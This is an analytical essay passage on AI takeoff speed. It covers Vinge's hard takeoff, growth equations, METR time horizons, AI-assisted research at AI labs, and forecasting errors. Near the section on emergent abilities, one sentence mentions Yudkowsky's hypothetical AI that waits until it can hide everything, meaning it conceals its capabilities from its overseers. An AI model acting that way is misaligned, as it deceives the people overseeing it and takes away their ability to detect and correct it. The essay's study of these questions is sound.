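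Even that may be generous. Christiano noted that theorem proving had attracted little investment and offered almost no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about progress in crowded and valuable fields. He and Yudkowsky were also hopeful about similar methods. The gold medal also had a slightly worse precursor. In 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages and the computation took two to three days. The gold medal came sooner than Christiano expected but through the kind of steps he expected, so it is better evidence about when powerful AI will arrive than about how fast it will then improve.

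### What the equation says about hours

Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano all disagreed about how quickly improvements get harder compared with how quickly the improver gets better. Economists who study research productivity have a simple equation for this, and modellers of takeoff have borrowed it. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

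growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast improvements get harder as software gets better. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies as A^(λ−β), and r determines whether progress speeds up. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before. If r is exactly 1, the doublings keep a steady pace, as with Hanson's engineer, whose job gets harder exactly as fast as the engineer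 improves. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

Each doubling takes 2^(−β(r−1)) times as long as the previous one. The table shows what a takeoff measured in hours would require, applying this formula to three invented cases, all with β = 0.5.

| First doubling takes | r | Doublings before one takes under 100 hours | Time that passes first | Software gain by then | Time for all later doublings |
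| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 65 | nearly 15 years | about 4 × 10^19 | about 60 days |
| 12 months | 2 | 13 | about 3.4 years | about 8,000 | about 14 days |
| 1 month | 2 | 6 | about 3 months | 64 | about 13 days |

The last column comes close to Vinge's "just a few hundred hours". With r at 2, the equation produces infinitely many doublings in about 330 hours. But these hours are the final stage of an acceleration that has already gone on for months or years, and it would have obvious precursors. Christiano's own sketch is steeper than any of these cases. Its doubling times of 12, 6 and 3 months correspond to an r of 3 with the same β, and the whole series would take two years. Christiano and Vinge could be describing the same curve and disagreeing only about when takeoff begins.

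The equation also weakens the comparison with a nuclear pile. Crossing r = 1 turns slowing growth into runaway growth, but near the threshold the difference takes a very long time to show. Suppose again that the first doubling takes 12 months and β is 0.5. After a hundred doublings, the next one would take about 17 months if r were 0.99 and about 8.5 months if it were 1.01. A pile runs away quickly because a generation of neutrons lasts a small fraction of a second, whereas a generation of AI systems lasts much longer.

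The doubling time can also fall to hours without the long approach if research effort, R, jumps. If λ is 1, a sudden hundredfold increase in research effort cuts a one-year doubling to 88 hours. If λ is 0.6, as in the first row of the table, the same increase cuts it to about 23 days. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he imagined that a laboratory with one working artificial brain could make it a hundred times larger by adding a hundred times as many processors, and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. Christiano expected AI to take over research gradually, so that no such jump would occur. Research effort is an input to the equation, so the equation can't settle whether one new system could suddenly supply so much of it.

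### Training runs, experiments and ceilings

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) apply this reasoning to AI systems that could carry out the whole cycle of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing the finished model. They argue that such systems could set off a runaway loop even if nobody built any more chips. Based on evidence of how much past research effort improved AI algorithms, they think the loop could overcome diminishing returns, which means an r above 1 in the equation.

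They also examine two obstacles that the equation leaves out. The first is that training a new system from scratch takes months. If a run takes three months, it cannot fit within a 100-hour takeoff unless somebody first makes training more than twenty times faster. Otherwise, all the improvement would have to come from changes to an existing system. The second is that improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power, and a million AI researchers sharing the same chips cannot run a million times as many experiments.

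How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. If doubling the number of researchers, with no new chips, yields only 41 per cent more useful research, the effective r is halved. A value of 1.2 becomes 0.6 and the explosion fizzles out, while a value of 2 becomes 1 and progress continues at a constant pace. Eth and Davidson see possible workarounds, because better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for both experiments and training runs. On that view, each advance loosens the limits on the next. But a limit that loosens over months still rules out a takeoff that lasts a week or less, so this reply supports a fast takeoff much better than it supports Vinge's hard takeoff.

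Software gains must also reach a ceiling, because a given chip can do only so much. If that ceiling were a millionfold gain, or about 20 doublings, growth in the first row of the table would stop after about 11 years, when a doubling still took about three months. With r at 2, the doubling time would fall below 100 hours well before software reached the ceiling. A takeoff in hours therefore needs high returns, a great deal of room for improvement, and few delays from experiments or training.

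Tom Davidson had built a broader "compute-centric" model in 2023. It estimates AI's abilities from the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms, and adds a feedback loop in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks and so speeds up research on chips and software. Davidson measured takeoff from the point when AI could readily do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy to the point when it could do all of them. He thought this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

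Vinge started counting at roughly human level, so the stretch he called a takeoff is mostly that last year. For the earlier stretch, from AI that can do 20 per cent of tasks to AI that can do all of them, Davidson gave about a 50 per cent chance to less than three years, 25 per cent to less than one year and 10 per cent to less than three months, assuming human-level AI arrives by 2100. He warned that the last figure was especially shaky, and a climb of days or weeks could account for only part of it. When he started the clock at AI that can do 20 per cent of AI research, which he expected to come earlier, he gave only about 10 per cent to any duration under a year.

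## How fast AI has advanced, 2012 to December 2026

The present run of AI progress began in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the main object in a photograph. The right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The winning error rate had fallen by about 2.4 points the year before, so AlexNet's improvement equalled more than four years of progress at that pace. Later winners cut the rate to 3.6 per cent by 2015.

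Developers then made such networks far larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 40 million times as much computation to train as AlexNet. In 2024 it estimated that the computation used to train leading models had grown four to five times a year since 2010, doubling about every five and a half months. That growth came mostly from companies buying more chips and running them for longer, and only a small part came from Moore's law.

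Algorithms improved too. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Together the two trends multiply effective computing power by roughly 13 a year, doubling it about every three months. Nearly all of this growth came from human work and spending, so fast progress in what models can do is not in itself a sign that AI is improving AI.

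### Go and chess in a matter of hours

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, is a famous example of AI progress within hours. It started from random moves and learned Go only by playing itself. Its network proposed moves and estimated who was winning. A search program used those estimates to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network had proposed. Training then adjusted the network to better match the search's choices and the results of the games, which made the next search stronger.

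After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to none. By then it had played 4.9 million games against itself, which would take a person playing five games a day about 2,700 years. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned several games the same way. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training, and the leading program for shogi, or Japanese chess, after less than two.

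Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero favoured his side of the Foom debate, and by more than he would have predicted. He argued that a fairly simple design had played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and that DeepMind had not needed to trade parts or content with other projects. Hanson answered that computer science had already produced many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool, and said nobody knew how many a general intelligence would need.

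AlphaGo Zero went from beginner to better than every human Go player in less than two days, which refutes any claim that a machine must stay near the human level for long. Hanson was right, though, that one game is little evidence of how many insights general intelligence requires.

AlphaGo Zero learned under unusually good conditions. A computer can simulate Go perfectly with very little computation, the result of each game is unambiguous, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of the right strength. AI research has few of these advantages, since the only way to learn exactly how a three-month training run will turn out is to complete it. AlphaGo Zero also improved only its play. DeepMind had set its learning method, network design and chips, and these did not change, so it was not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

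### Time horizons

For work outside games, the best-known series comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity first attempt each task, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to its results:

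chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty in terms of human time, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which METR published in March 2025, introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The best public model at the time had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks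 with checkable answers.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 2,600 hours, or 26 times the 100 hours in Vinge's 2005 definition of a hard takeoff. At that pace, a 27-hour horizon would grow by less than 3 per cent, or about 45 minutes, in 100 hours. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 3.6 months is the time for a single doubling on a set of tasks, while Vinge's 100 hours is the time for the whole transition from human-level to superhuman AI. If that transition took ten doublings, a number chosen only for illustration, a hard takeoff would require one every ten hours, which is 260 times faster than the present pace.

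The pace seems reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times, including failed attempts that METR had ignored, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR happened to give its hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possibility that remains untested.

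Some doublings of the time horizon may be easier than others, though. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models went from 3 minutes to 30 in roughly 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the apparent speed-up around then. It can't explain the fast doublings since, which came on longer tasks.

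A bigger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real work. They are self-contained and computers can score them, so they also suit reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress in code and mathematics. Models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

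Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's series with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR's testers are new to each task and need longer than an insider would, but that is far from enough to explain a factor of 33. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

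### AI doing AI research

OpenAI's figures also bear on the feedback loop that takeoff models depend on. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. A success rate of about half suggests a horizon of roughly two or three hours on real research, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

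The agents' results varied widely around the average. Efosa Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The rise since March is also a little hard to interpret, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. They may have learned to pick suitable tasks, which would exaggerate the improvement, or handed over harder ones as the agents got better, which would hide some of it.

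A high success rate on tasks doesn't show how much faster research as a whole is going. METR tried to measure that at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

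Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Still, even the low end of the interval would mean the loop is no longer negligible.

Tom Davidson, who built the compute-centric model of takeoff, split the feedback loop in AI research into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he found the first step much stronger than he had thought. He took a twofold speed-up with no shortage of computing power for experiments as ruling out the most pessimistic views of the second step, though a shortage could still appear later. He slightly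 raised his estimate of the third. Overall, he expected full automation of AI research sooner than before, but made a smaller upward revision to his estimate of an intelligence explosion afterwards.

Doubling the speed of research turns a year's work into six months' work. To fit that year's work into the 100 hours of Vinge's claim, AI would have to make research almost 90 times as fast.

### Forecasts and warning signs

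Most forecasters underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, assessed 18 months of predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, and the general public did worst. AI experts also underestimated the pace of progress, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

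Todd traced his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had guessed that it would slow halfway back to the old trend. He had also misread low scores. On the curve that benchmarks tend to follow, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so a model with a very low score may need only a few more such gains to reach a high one.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem on par with the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

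Not every forecast was too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought that much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because a new model had already scored about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original forecast, although METR measured it on harder tasks.

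Vinge's hard takeoff would come as a surprise, without obvious precursors. So far the surprises have mostly been about timing. AlexNet belonged to a family of networks that dated from the 1980s, and a similar network had won a traffic-sign recognition contest the year before. In mathematics, AI went from a silver medal at the Olympiad to a gold and then to open problems in a little over two years, which was very fast but skipped no stages.

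Some abilities did seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in response that most of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a ten-part answer counts only when every part is right, a model that gets each part right 50 per cent of the time scores 0.1 per cent, one that gets each right 90 per cent of the time scores 35 per cent, and one that gets each right 99 per cent of the time scores 90 per cent.

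So a smooth measure would have given warning, at least to someone who knew where to look. But plenty of real work is also all or nothing, so gradual improvement in the underlying ability can still have sudden consequences. One false step invalidates a proof, and the AI in Yudkowsky's example likewise waits until it can hide everything.

### The logarithm rule

Vinge half-jokingly proposed a rule about software that would explain how progress might instead fade out. In its 1998 form, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's speed, bandwidth and memory, so each tenfold increase in hardware would bring the same improvement. Vinge added that he did not claim it was a true principle, and he called it "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure effectiveness.

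The answer depends on the measure. The most direct measure is loss, which is how badly a language model predicts the next word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls by about 11 per cent for every tenfold increase in training computation. With three such increases, a loss of 3.0 would drop to 2.67, then 2.38, then 2.12. Each drop is smaller than the last, so by this measure software does slightly worse than Vinge's rule.

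Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, fits the rule much better. For years at a time, it has risen by a fairly steady number of points while computing power multiplied. The rise sped up in 2024 and, judging by METR's work at Anthropic, may have sped up again since October 2025.

Time horizons do not follow the logarithmic rule, under which each tenfold increase in computation would add a fixed number of minutes. If training computation grows 4.5-fold a year, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about sixfold for each tenfold increase in computation, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 35-fold. Better algorithms account for part of that growth.

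All three results can be true of the same models, because adding a fixed number of index points can correspond to multiplying the time horizon by a fixed factor. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no available measure has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature. If he is right, we can't say whether AI improves logarithmically or exponentially without specifying what the improvement is for. For someone deciding which jobs to give a machine, the length of task it can finish is more useful than its loss, and by that measure Vinge's brake has not appeared.

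### Output and jobs

The world outside AI laboratories has changed far more slowly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that daily life mostly carried on as before when chatbots passed the popular version of the Turing test by conversing like people. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, which was more than superforecasters had expected for the end of the year but still less than a thousandth of world output.

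Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effects on output or employment by now, and Todd finds that it has had none. At the end of 2025 AI helped with 5.7 per cent of work tasks, more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had expected but still a small share. World output is not undergoing anything like the doubling in Christiano's test.

Lasting technological unemployment, one of Vinge's warning signs, has not appeared on a large scale either. This may be because organisations need years to rearrange their work around a new tool, as Max More argued in 1998, or because models are less useful in real jobs than on tests, as Naam's figures suggest. Data on output and employment alone cannot separate the two explanations.
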